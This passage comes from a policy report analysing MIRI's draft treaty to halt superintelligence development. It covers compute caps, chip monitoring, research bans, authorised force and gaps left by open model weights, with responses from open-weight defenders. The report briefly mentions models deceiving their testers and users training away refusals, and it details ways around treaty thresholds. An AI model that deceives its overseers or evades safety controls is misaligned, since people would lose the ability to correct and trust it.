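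Yudkowsky and Soares note on their website that 16 is twice the number the book called clearly safe, and think it would probably remain safe for some time. The number follows from the time that training takes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and about twice as many at 8-bit precision. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training that uses half of the chip's capacity, which brings the figure back to 989 trillion. Sixteen chips then need

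10²² ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about 7.3 days, to enter the middle band, and two years to reach the cap. Eight chips would take twice as long, whereas a data centre with 100,000 could pass the cap in less than three hours. Somebody with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore do a medium-sized run without reporting it, but would need a lot of patience to do a prohibited one.

Countries would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to locate all clusters above the limit, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials had certified their destruction. Private owners could keep their hardware, and large data centres could stay where they are. The owner of a small cluster might have to send it to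 a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Large sites are easy to find because they use so much electricity. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that if a government hid a data centre inside a mountain and ran it on diesel generators, it would need about one tank truck of fuel a day for 10,000 chips and twenty for 200,000. Scher and colleagues think investigators could easily find 100,000 chips in one place and probably 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. They schedule registration of 100-chip clusters for around day 100 and of 16-chip clusters for the second year, long after the treaty's 120-day deadline. For at least the first year, countries would therefore be enforcing a higher limit than the treaty sets.

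The treaty would also require new chips to be tracked from the factory to a declared facility. A factory that officials cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This would affect few companies, since the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML supplies. Taiwan would be hard to include as an ordinary member because its status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan has not joined that treaty but accepts its inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

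The treaty would normally allow chip sales between members but not to other countries, which would give those countries a reason to join. It would set stricter rules for sales of manufacturing equipment, even between members. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but a country that joined, built its own factories and then left could keep making chips for much longer.

Declared data centres could continue to run existing models, including versions of ChatGPT already in use. Inspectors would check that nobody used the chips to train new ones. They might install cameras, measure power use, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also limit the connections between chips, because 2025 training methods need much faster connections than inference does. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher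 and colleagues believe that chips secure enough for remote monitoring probably need another two to five years of development, and that inspectors would have to be physically present at first. The United States already stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

This monitoring is designed to catch training. Scher and colleagues think it would be much harder to tell whether an existing model was doing something dangerous, such as helping with prohibited AI research. They wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to help much with that research. If developers had already trained a model that could help substantially when the treaty began, governments would also need to monitor inference, using more intrusive methods that might not work. This is their main argument against waiting for clearer signs of danger. They say the treaty would probably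 be sufficient if countries adopted it soon, but they do not say the same about adopting it later.

### The restrictions on research

As MIRI had warned NTIA, a limit on computing becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. Officials would have to keep lowering the thresholds and monitoring smaller clusters until they were monitoring ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

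Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of average progress. Officials could see that a steady trend was making the treaty unstable, but a jump might give them little warning. A different approach to AI might need so little computing that limits on chips would have little effect. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the limits effective.

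The draft treaty would restrict research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many unmonitored sites, and improvements to AI chips or how they are made. It includes chip research partly because a data centre with more efficient chips needs less electricity and is easier to hide. A division of the treaty's technical body would classify this research as either "controlled" or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work under review. Countries would have to forbid prohibited work and could not fund, host, teach or publish it.

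Each country would create or appoint an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. Foreign officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and auditors could work inside organisations that used to do AI research. People who reported violations would get protection from retaliation and, if they needed it, asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people are critical to frontier work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. However, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers might escape notice.

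US law has some precedent for this. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person works for a private company. It is still unresolved whether this is compatible with the constitutional right to free speech. The Supreme Court might have settled the question in 1979, when the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

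### Inspections, sanctions and force

A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for an explanation, which the other would have to give within five days. It could also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. If the treaty's executive council agreed, the accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, demand that the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the drafts call Protective Actions.

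The draft treaty would allow member countries to take actions including cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, countries must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Force has to be necessary and proportionate, and countries may not use it to take territory or change a government. The attacker has to explain publicly what it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop. The other members agree not to treat a justified attack as aggression and not to retaliate.

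One country may act alone if it has credible evidence, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. The target may be another member or a country that never signed. The draft treaty presumes that exceeding the training cap is an attempt to build superintelligence, so a large but otherwise ordinary training run could be legal grounds for an attack, provided that force was necessary and proportionate.

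Scher and colleagues note that treaties often leave such threats unstated, but they prefer to state them because they think deterrence is central to the agreement and written conditions might prevent abuse. Their precedents include Stuxnet, the computer program that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These are precedents for the use of force, but Iran had not promised to accept either attack, so they are weak precedents for a treaty that authorises force.

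A country may leave the treaty after 12 months' notice, during which it must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They mention that countries could add stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

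### How the November version differs

The two versions share most of their text, but Scher and colleagues changed who decides and how much discretion officials have.

| Subject | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries | The United States and China at first, each with a veto |
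| Approval of medium-sized training runs | Automatic if the agency does not respond within 30 days | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Methods allowed in those runs | No list | Only techniques on an approved list |
| Size limit for unmonitored clusters | 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity | The same, and no more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory |
| Restricted research on training methods | Any that improves frontier models or makes AI more efficient | Only if it significantly advances AI towards superintelligence or dramatically cuts the computing needed |
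| Challenge inspections | Majority vote of the council | Agreement of all council members |

The website version resembles a UN agency. All members meet every year, elect countries to ten council seats and share the costs, and any country can block an amendment to the main text by voting against it. In the November version, the two leading AI powers run and fund the agreement, can amend it by themselves, and may invite others onto the council. Scher and colleagues justify this by citing "underlying geopolitical realities" and the need to change the rules quickly. A company in India or France would need the consent of both an American and a Chinese inspector for a medium-sized training run, while its own government might have no vote on the rules.

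The vetoes also weaken the treaty's protection against cheating by its two most important members, the United States and China. A challenge inspection needs the whole council's agreement, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Either could also block a finding that its own use of force was unjustified. In the website version, a majority could overrule them. To compensate, Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence services. Each country would run an independent verification effort, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned. The website version keeps information about declared training runs inside the agency unless the agency finds a violation.

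The agency could prevent approval by silence if it extended the 30 days, which it could do as often as it liked, though the country concerned could appeal against excessive delay. Even so, the website version, unlike the November version, would let a run begin because an overworked agency had missed a deadline.

The list of approved techniques also helps enforce the limits on research, because if inspectors find an unfamiliar method in a declared run, they have evidence that someone has done restricted research. But the list would also prevent developers from trying new ideas in the middle band until officials had added them. The memory limit is meant to stop groups from secretly training large models across many small clusters. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so a set of slower chips with more memory than that would now need monitoring too.

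The research restrictions changed most. The website version covers any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models, and all research into forms of AI other than machine learning. It also lets officials monitor researchers' employment and whereabouts, while the November version lets them monitor only employment. The November version restricts other forms of AI only if they would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and it explicitly permits research for particular uses such as drug discovery or climate modelling. It's not clear how much narrower the November version would be in practice. In their commentary on the same article, Scher and colleagues write that the prohibition would have to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train. Officials who followed the commentary would end up with restrictions close to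 those in the website version.

### Ending the halt and getting it started

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. The conditions for ending it might include years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse and proliferation. A single, cautious AI project under worldwide monitoring might then go ahead. Governments could also insist on first dealing with unemployment, the concentration of power or the risk of war.

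The treaty's articles include none of these conditions. The treaty has no end date, and both the United States and China would have to agree to relax its main limits permanently. Either country could therefore prolong the halt even if most experts considered it unnecessary. Miotti's draft, by contrast, let the international agency lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

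Scher and colleagues think a shorter pause, of perhaps five years, might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They also consider whether AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous if their own goals were wrong. Scher and colleagues think relying on AI for this research might work if developers were much more cautious than they are today, but they would not stake humanity's survival on it.

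They also admit that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, since in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

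For this reason they sketch a gradual route. The United States and China would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on each other's critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips. They would then open lines of communication between senior officials, tell each other about their most powerful systems, and announce large training runs in advance. They would adopt the full limits only after testing ways to check on each other. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, advise in a note to the website version against smaller steps that merely preserve the option of a halt, because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time.

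MIRI answers the objection about political will by noting that many policies seem impossible until they suddenly pass. A near-disaster, a popular movement or better-informed politicians could change what governments are willing to do. These are ways support could appear, but they give no reason to expect it before developers train a model that the treaty's monitoring cannot contain.

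## How the treaty deals with model weights

Neither version of MIRI's draft treaty makes it an offence to publish a model's weights. The fifteen articles restrict training, research, chips and chip factories, and Article I forbids countries from developing or deploying superintelligence. The word "weights" appears in the articles only in the definition of a training run, as an example of the numbers that training adjusts. In the November version, Scher and colleagues use "nonproliferation" mainly to mean export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

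This is a little surprising, because a few months earlier Barnett and colleagues had listed limits on open release among their measures against proliferation and rated those limits technically ready. Scher and colleagues discuss published weights in a note on Article IV and in an appendix on what governments could do beforehand.

### Models that are already public

The note on Article IV is about the 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues expect developers to have published the weights of many of these models before a treaty takes effect. They think governments could not feasibly stop people from using the published models, but could stop them from modifying the models heavily. They therefore cap post-training separately at 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the cap for new models.

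The treaty counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Without this rule, a developer could take a published model, continue its original training for another 10²⁴ FLOP, and claim that this was an ordinary permitted run. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* confirmed that people could keep using older models, however much compute went into them, and could train them further up to the cap.

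For a model with 70 billion weights, training takes about 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the cap would allow about 240 billion tokens of further training. If the developer originally used 15 trillion tokens, that is 1.6 percent more. The cap is about 3 percent of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3 and 2 percent of that used for gpt-oss-120B. It would have blocked at least one real change, DeepSeek's further training of V3 to build its reasoning model R1. Scher and colleagues give totals of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, which suggests that the extra training took several times the cap, although both figures are rounded.

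Smaller changes would remain legal, including removing a model's refusals. Fine-tuning the same 70-billion-weight model on ten million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, around 1/2,400 of the level at which developers must report a run. The cap is meant to stop people from turning an old model into a much more capable one, and it does almost nothing to prevent misuse of published models.

It's uncertain how well the cap would work. MIRI acknowledges that researchers know much less about how computing power affects a model's abilities in post-training and inference than in initial training. Scher and colleagues write that a new method that made much better use of fine-tuning or inference would be a major risk to the agreement. If the weights of strong models were public, anyone who learned of such a method could apply it to them.

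The cap also applies to each run separately, and neither draft limits the total across runs. This matters more for published weights than for private ones, because one group could train a public model to just below the cap and publish the result for another group to train further. Officials would know about these runs, since any run above 10²² FLOP needs approval, but they wouldn't be told about smaller ones. A hundred successive runs just below 10²² FLOP would total nearly 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on training methods designed to evade the thresholds, and negotiators could add a limit on cumulative training. But to enforce that limit, officials would need to know about all the training that strangers in different countries had done on a model before the latest person downloaded it.

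A published model can also become more useful without any training. The drafts define the methods behind frontier models to exclude techniques that do not change the weights, such as prompting. Scher and colleagues note that someone could discover a new way of prompting that makes an old model perform much better on an important test, and they want the treaty's technical body to watch for this. If the body found such a case, it could lower the thresholds for new training, but it could do nothing about copies people already had.

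### What sixteen chips can do with a downloaded model

The limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters works reasonably well for new models, because a cluster of that size would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which MIRI calls "unprecedentedly long" for a training run. Scher and colleagues give no equivalent figure for the post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP, but at their rate of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, 16 chips would reach it in about 73 days. The table adds the post-training cap to their schedule for finding clusters.

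| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²³ FLOP (older models) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (new models) | Planned registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 years | 32 years | Never |

Somebody with 16 unmonitored chips could reach the post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP in less than three months and do five runs of that size in a year. Going over the cap would be illegal, since the treaty's training limits apply to all chips, but inspectors wouldn't be there to see it. To make 10²³ FLOP also take two years, governments would have to monitor every cluster larger than 1.6 H100s, which means any pair of chips. Scher and colleagues mention that the limit might later have to fall to 8 chips, but this would only double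 the time to 146 days. MIRI writes that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably.

The 73-day figure is close to a best case for someone who cheats. Scher and colleagues call their assumptions about the chips "realistic but optimistic", and memory also limits what the cluster can train. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, and by a common rule of thumb ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per weight, so the cluster could fully retrain a model of at most about 80 billion weights. A larger model would require a method that uses less memory, such as leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones.

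Running a model takes far less memory. At one byte per weight, a common level of precision, 1,280 gigabytes can hold a model with a trillion weights, about the size of Kimi K2, and leave 280 gigabytes for the text it is processing. If such a model used all of its weights for every token, it would need 2 × 10¹² operations per token, and 16 H100s could in principle produce nearly 8,000 tokens a second. Real output would be lower because chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, but many large open models are faster because they use only a small part of their weights for each token.

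Smaller models need even less hardware. The roughly 120 billion weights of gpt-oss-120B take up 60 gigabytes at half a byte each, so they fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single H100 chip. OpenAI trained this model with about five times the computation that the treaty would allow for a new one, but people could continue to run it on one chip, which would not have to be registered.

One rule in the November version, a limit on memory, restricts the size of the models people could run on unmonitored chips. A model with several trillion weights, at one byte each, would not fit in a legal unmonitored cluster. The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same post-training cap but no limit on memory, so somebody could assemble slower chips with more memory and run larger models without telling anyone.

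Inspectors would see only part of what people did with public models. In a declared data centre, they could check that the owner was running an old model and not training a new one, but they could not monitor smaller clusters. This gap is tolerable only if the public models are not very dangerous, and MIRI believed that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense.

### Whether the treaty would restrict new releases

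Article VIII comes closest to forbidding a developer from publishing a model after the treaty takes effect. It bars countries from sharing prohibited research and lists "publishing" as one way of sharing it.

Weights, however, are a product of research, not research itself. Article VIII restricts improvements to training methods and to chips. The drafts' definition of the methods used for frontier models includes architectures, training algorithms and ways of generating data, but not finished models. If a developer used only methods from before the treaty, its weights would reveal no prohibited research. If it used a prohibited method, publishing the model might well break the ban, because a release normally includes a description of the architecture, which people need to run the model. But the developer would already have broken the treaty by doing the research.

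The same clause forbids countries from assisting prohibited research by "providing controlled tools or chips". The drafts do not define a controlled tool. The division that decides what counts as restricted research could perhaps classify a model as a controlled tool if it was good at AI research, which would make some releases illegal. Scher and colleagues do not propose this reading.

A developer who trained a model legally would face few obstacles to publishing it. Below 10²² FLOP, the treaty imposes no conditions. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the technical body may ask for the finished model and test it, but the tests are meant to show whether the treaty's thresholds need to change. The drafts let officials pause a training run, but do not explicitly let them block publication of the finished model or delay it until the test results are in. If the developer published on the day training ended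 and the tests then revealed a dangerous ability, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the training thresholds for thirty days. This would prevent similar models from being trained, but the first model would already be public.

Governments could close this gap fairly easily. In the November version, the inspectors who approve medium-sized training runs may demand modifications, so they could refuse to approve a run unless the developer agreed to keep the weights private until officials had tested the model. They could attach the same condition to exemptions for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. This rule would resemble MIRI's 2024 request to NTIA that developers test a model thoroughly before releasing it. Read literally, the draft treaty is looser on this point than MIRI's earlier advice.

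The more serious gap concerns models that companies trained before the treaty and kept private. A company could publish one without training anything, doing prohibited research or moving any chips, so none of the treaty's specific limits clearly applies. Article I bars countries from permitting activities that "materially advance toward ASI", but it adds "as described in this Agreement", and the later articles do not describe the release of weights. The drafts would also allow countries to attack a project only if it aimed to develop or deploy superintelligence, and it would be hard to argue that publishing an older model had that aim.

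This gap would matter more once the halt began. Nobody could legally train a new frontier model, so the quickest way for public models to improve would be for somebody to publish or steal the leading companies' private weights. The articles do not require companies to guard those weights. Scher and colleagues recommend better security for AI projects, but only in their appendix of preparatory steps.

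Published weights also weaken two measures against countries outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could, if necessary, deny those countries access to AI models on company servers. That would achieve little if people there could download models of similar ability. The treaty also requires a country that is leaving to help certify, during its notice period, that it will be unable to deploy systems above the treaty's thresholds. The country would give up its large chip clusters but could keep small ones. Because those are enough to run gpt-oss-120B, inspectors could not honestly certify that the country was unable to deploy such systems.

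### What governments could do before a treaty

The November version's only proposal for regulating releases is in its list of steps governments could start immediately. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States work with China on standards for open model weights and for evaluations, to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks such as the development of biological weapons. They also want a US agency to assess what open-source models, among other developments, mean for national security.

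The proposal on standards takes up one line. It leaves open which test results would rule out a release, who would do the testing, and what would happen to a company that ignored the standards. Including China makes sense because if only American developers followed a standard, companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot could still publish an equivalent model. The American and Chinese governments also both have reasons to keep biological weapons away from terrorists, whatever they think about superintelligence, so an agreement on this subject may be easier to reach than a halt.

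From MIRI's point of view, the proposal has a more basic limitation, because a model could pass every CBRN test and still be very good at AI research. MIRI singles out this ability because its spread would make the restrictions on research harder to verify. A standard for protecting the off switch would have to cover skill at AI research too.

Scher and colleagues present the gradual route to a treaty as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. It would give governments slightly more warning. In its second stage, the United States and China would notify each other before deploying models above an agreed threshold. If "deployment" included releasing weights, which is irreversible, each government could object before the other's companies did so, but would have no right to stop them. The two governments would also share information about their most powerful systems, but not weights or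 algorithms. None of the scenario's six stages explicitly limits open release, so developers might keep publishing better models throughout the negotiations.

### When running a model becomes the danger

Scher and colleagues write that governments would have to control inference as well as training once a model could cause a catastrophe simply by being run. The same would apply to a model that could automate much of AI development, because people could use it to find more efficient algorithms, which would make up for the limits on chips.

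Many of the treaty's inspection methods would then stop working, because they assume that inference is harmless. Slow connections between chips, for example, would not prevent dangerous inference. Inspectors would have to find out which model a data centre was running and what its users were doing with it. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher had acknowledged how hard it is to distinguish benign from dangerous AI when checking whether countries comply.

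Companies do some of this work today. Many look for users trying to make biological weapons, for instance. Scher and colleagues do not know how thorough this monitoring is, or whether it would remain reliable if models became more capable. Companies also cannot monitor people who run downloaded weights on their own chips.

The treaty bases its size limit for unmonitored clusters on how long it would take to train a prohibited model. For a dangerous model with public weights, governments would have to base the limit on how much hardware people need to run it. A trillion-weight model at one byte per weight fits into 13 H100s, which is below the treaty's limit of 16. A model the size of gpt-oss-120B fits into one, or into less if the user keeps some of the weights in ordinary memory and accepts slower answers, so officials would have to search for individual chips and home computers.

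A public model that was good at AI research would also make the research ban harder to enforce. The treaty relies on few people having the necessary skills. With a downloaded model that had those skills, a programmer unknown to any agency might do the work of a research team. If the weights were only on a few companies' servers, governments could still guard or delete them and supervise their use.

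MIRI judged that existing models were not yet dangerous in this sense, but noted that AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological and chemical weapons. It also cited anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up AI development inside the companies, and OpenAI's plan to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI imagined that its agreement might take effect one or two years after it wrote this, and thought it plausible that AI could carry out frontier research by itself within "just a couple of years". On those estimates, the models that the treaty lets people keep might be dangerous by the time it takes effect.

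### What a release takes away from a halt

Scher and colleagues think their treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it today, even though large models are already public. But their texts support the claim that each release before a halt raises the level of capability that the halt can no longer remove.

At a minimum, a halt would leave everyone with the best public model available when it began, plus any improvements from better prompting and permitted post-training. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones and predicts that the gap will stay about that size. If this is right, a halt would permanently leave the public with roughly what the leading companies had six months before it began.

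Governments can do almost nothing about weights that people have already downloaded, and MIRI's treaty does not try to take them back. A future release would barely change what a halt could achieve if the model were no better than those already public, but a much better model would change it permanently. The argument therefore gives little reason to restrict weak models, and the treaty would still let developers publish new models they had trained within its limits.

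Astral Codex Ten observes that a few people have proposed policies that are "contingently incompatible" with open-weight AI, but that all of them treat the loss of open weights as collateral damage. This describes the draft treaty fairly well. It would end the training of frontier models by open and closed developers alike, so there would be no new frontier models to release.

The treaty would probably fail if somebody published a model that could automate AI research or cause a catastrophe on a handful of chips, because inspectors would have to control inference on hardware they cannot find. Nobody knows how capable a model would have to be for that. MIRI compares this uncertainty to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that AI development should halt now.

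## The case for keeping weights open

MIRI and defenders of open weights draw opposite conclusions from the uncertainty about which models would be dangerous. The defenders argue that it leaves governments with no sound basis for forbidding a release, and that governments should instead work on making society harder to damage. Most were responding to proposals to license AI companies, not to MIRI, and some of their best-known texts predate the draft treaty by two years. Their arguments still apply to the treaty, though several are stronger against licensing than against a worldwide halt.

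### What a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open models by their "marginal risk", which is how much they increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. For example, a test may show that a model gives good advice on growing a pathogen, but this does not show that publishing the model made anyone more dangerous, since the same advice may be in a library. The paper's 25 co-authors came from universities, civil-society groups and companies, including some that publish open models, such as Meta. They addressed the general debate over open and closed models, not MIRI in particular.

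*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, lists six steps for assessing the risk that open weights add. If the worry is that criminals will use a model to write scam emails, an analyst first specifies that threat, then estimates how much of it would happen without open models and how well existing defences, such as spam filters, cope. The analyst next gathers evidence of what the published weights add to the threat and assesses how hard it would be to defend against that addition. The last step is to state the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

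Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse, among them disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. They thought researchers disagreed so sharply because different studies had covered different steps of the assessment. They concluded that evidence was missing, not that open models were safe. They also accepted facts that MIRI relies on: developers cannot take weights back or see by default how people use them, and users can train away a model's safeguards.

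The US government took a similar approach. NTIA (2024), which had received MIRI's comment along with the others, published its recommendations that July. It had considered restricting weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and advised the government not to restrict weights "at this time". Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quoted NTIA's statement that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", even for someone who could predict a model's performance perfectly. NTIA did not rule out later restrictions and acknowledged that it could offer "relatively little insight" into future releases.

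Neither MIRI nor NTIA wanted to restrict the models of 2024. For later models, MIRI put the burden of proof on the developer, while NTIA wanted releases to continue until somebody had evidence of a specific risk. NTIA's rule is the normal one for new products, and it works well when a government can recall a product that turns out to be harmful. Nobody can recall released weights, so a government that waits for evidence may get it from a release it cannot undo.

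Evidence has also been slow to arrive. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. Even a good comparison at release does not show how much harm may follow, because people can fine-tune the model afterwards. The framework uses DeepSeek-R1 as an example of how better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model remains vulnerable to jailbreaks. It recommends the most intensive testing, with outside audits, for open models that exceed the best closed ones.

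Marginal risk is a useful test for ordinary releases, but it fits MIRI's concerns poorly. It covers deliberate misuse, whereas MIRI mainly fears systems that do harm without anyone intending it. It can also miss gradual change. If each of ten successive releases were 10 percent more useful to attackers than the one before, none would look alarming next to its predecessor, but the tenth would be about 2.6 times as useful as the original model.

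A new open model that only matches a closed one adds little risk today, because people can already use the closed one. But if governments wanted a halt in an emergency, they could order the company to switch off the closed model and could do nothing about downloaded copies of the open one. To preserve their ability to impose a halt, they would have to compare the open release with what would remain available after a shutdown.

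### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who co-wrote the marginal-risk paper, went further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They rejected nonproliferation, meaning any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build models, or a ban on open weights. Their argument was a general one, published months before MIRI's draft treaty. They want governments to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm when it comes.

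Narayanan and Kapoor argue that training a model to refuse misuse will always be unreliable, because the model lacks information about how its output will be used. A criminal who wants to break into a company might ask a model to gather public facts about an employee and later to write a friendly email. Neither request is malicious in itself, and the harm comes from combining them. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead rely mainly on email filters, browser warnings and more secure operating systems. For biological weapons, they would control access to dangerous materials and equipment. These defences work just as well if the attacker is using a stolen or foreign model.

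Nonproliferation, by contrast, depends on one barrier. If someone leaks a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, a society that relied on that barrier has little else to protect it. Restrictions could also leave everyone dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could expose everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the 2000s, when worms spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. They also worry that if developers made models useless for finding bugs, defenders would lose a tool while determined attackers could train their own models. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to find bugs in open-source software.

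Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI was dangerous enough to justify exceptional government action. They pointed out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding some software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and they became central to cyber defence without government restrictions. But they acknowledged that such changes were painful. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines, and AI might give attackers the advantage again. They thought hospitals, schools and power grids would be at real risk, and admitted that governments had done little to prepare them.

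MIRI's reply repeats Barnett and Scher's objection that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, are too hard to stop. Scher and colleagues add that in other fields, defences might eventually work but come too late. For instance, people may one day secure all critical computer systems, but AI will probably be able to attack them before that work is finished. Superintelligence might also invent entirely new dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology or methods of psychological manipulation. Scher and colleagues think it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one catastrophic technology will be too hard to defend against.

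Scher and colleagues' point about timing is strong, since Kapoor and Narayanan describe such a period in the history of the internet. Society recovered from computer worms, but it might not recover from an engineered pandemic. Scher and colleagues' claim about biology is weaker, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and each of these gives governments a chance to intervene. They do not show that these interventions would fail. Their remaining examples depend on superintelligence already existing, so they give a reason to prevent superintelligence but little reason to restrict today's open models.

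The two sides disagree more deeply about whether AI could escape human control at all. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the true risk might be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They expect organisations to test AI systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones, and to shut down or redesign those that misbehave. A system might deceive its testers, and researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem that AI can help to solve.

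Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on estimated probabilities of extinction. Car insurers can calculate risks from many past accidents, but nobody has comparable data about superintelligence, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This directly challenges Scher and colleagues, who cite surveys and public statements by experts and argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

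The criticism weakens the risk estimate more than the conclusion, because nobody can show that a risk is negligible without being able to estimate it. The asteroid comparison is also imperfect, because measuring an asteroid's path does not bring it closer, whereas developers might have to build superintelligence to learn whether it is controllable. Still, Scher and colleagues are asking people to accept very large restrictions, and there is no independent data that would persuade someone who finds their account of misalignment unconvincing.

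Narayanan and Kapoor count open releases as a resilience measure, but concede that such releases could backfire if superintelligence turned out to be possible, because they might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Other resilience measures, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whatever happens with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the measures that could backfire "cautiously" and want governments to be ready to change course. But a change of course would apply only to later releases, because governments could not recall weights that were already public.

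### Who gets the power

Jeremy Howard, who helps run the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, makes the best-known argument that restrictions would concentrate power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) was mainly responding to "Frontier AI Regulation", a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models. He also cited Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes on unauthorised data centres as an example of what enforcement would require.

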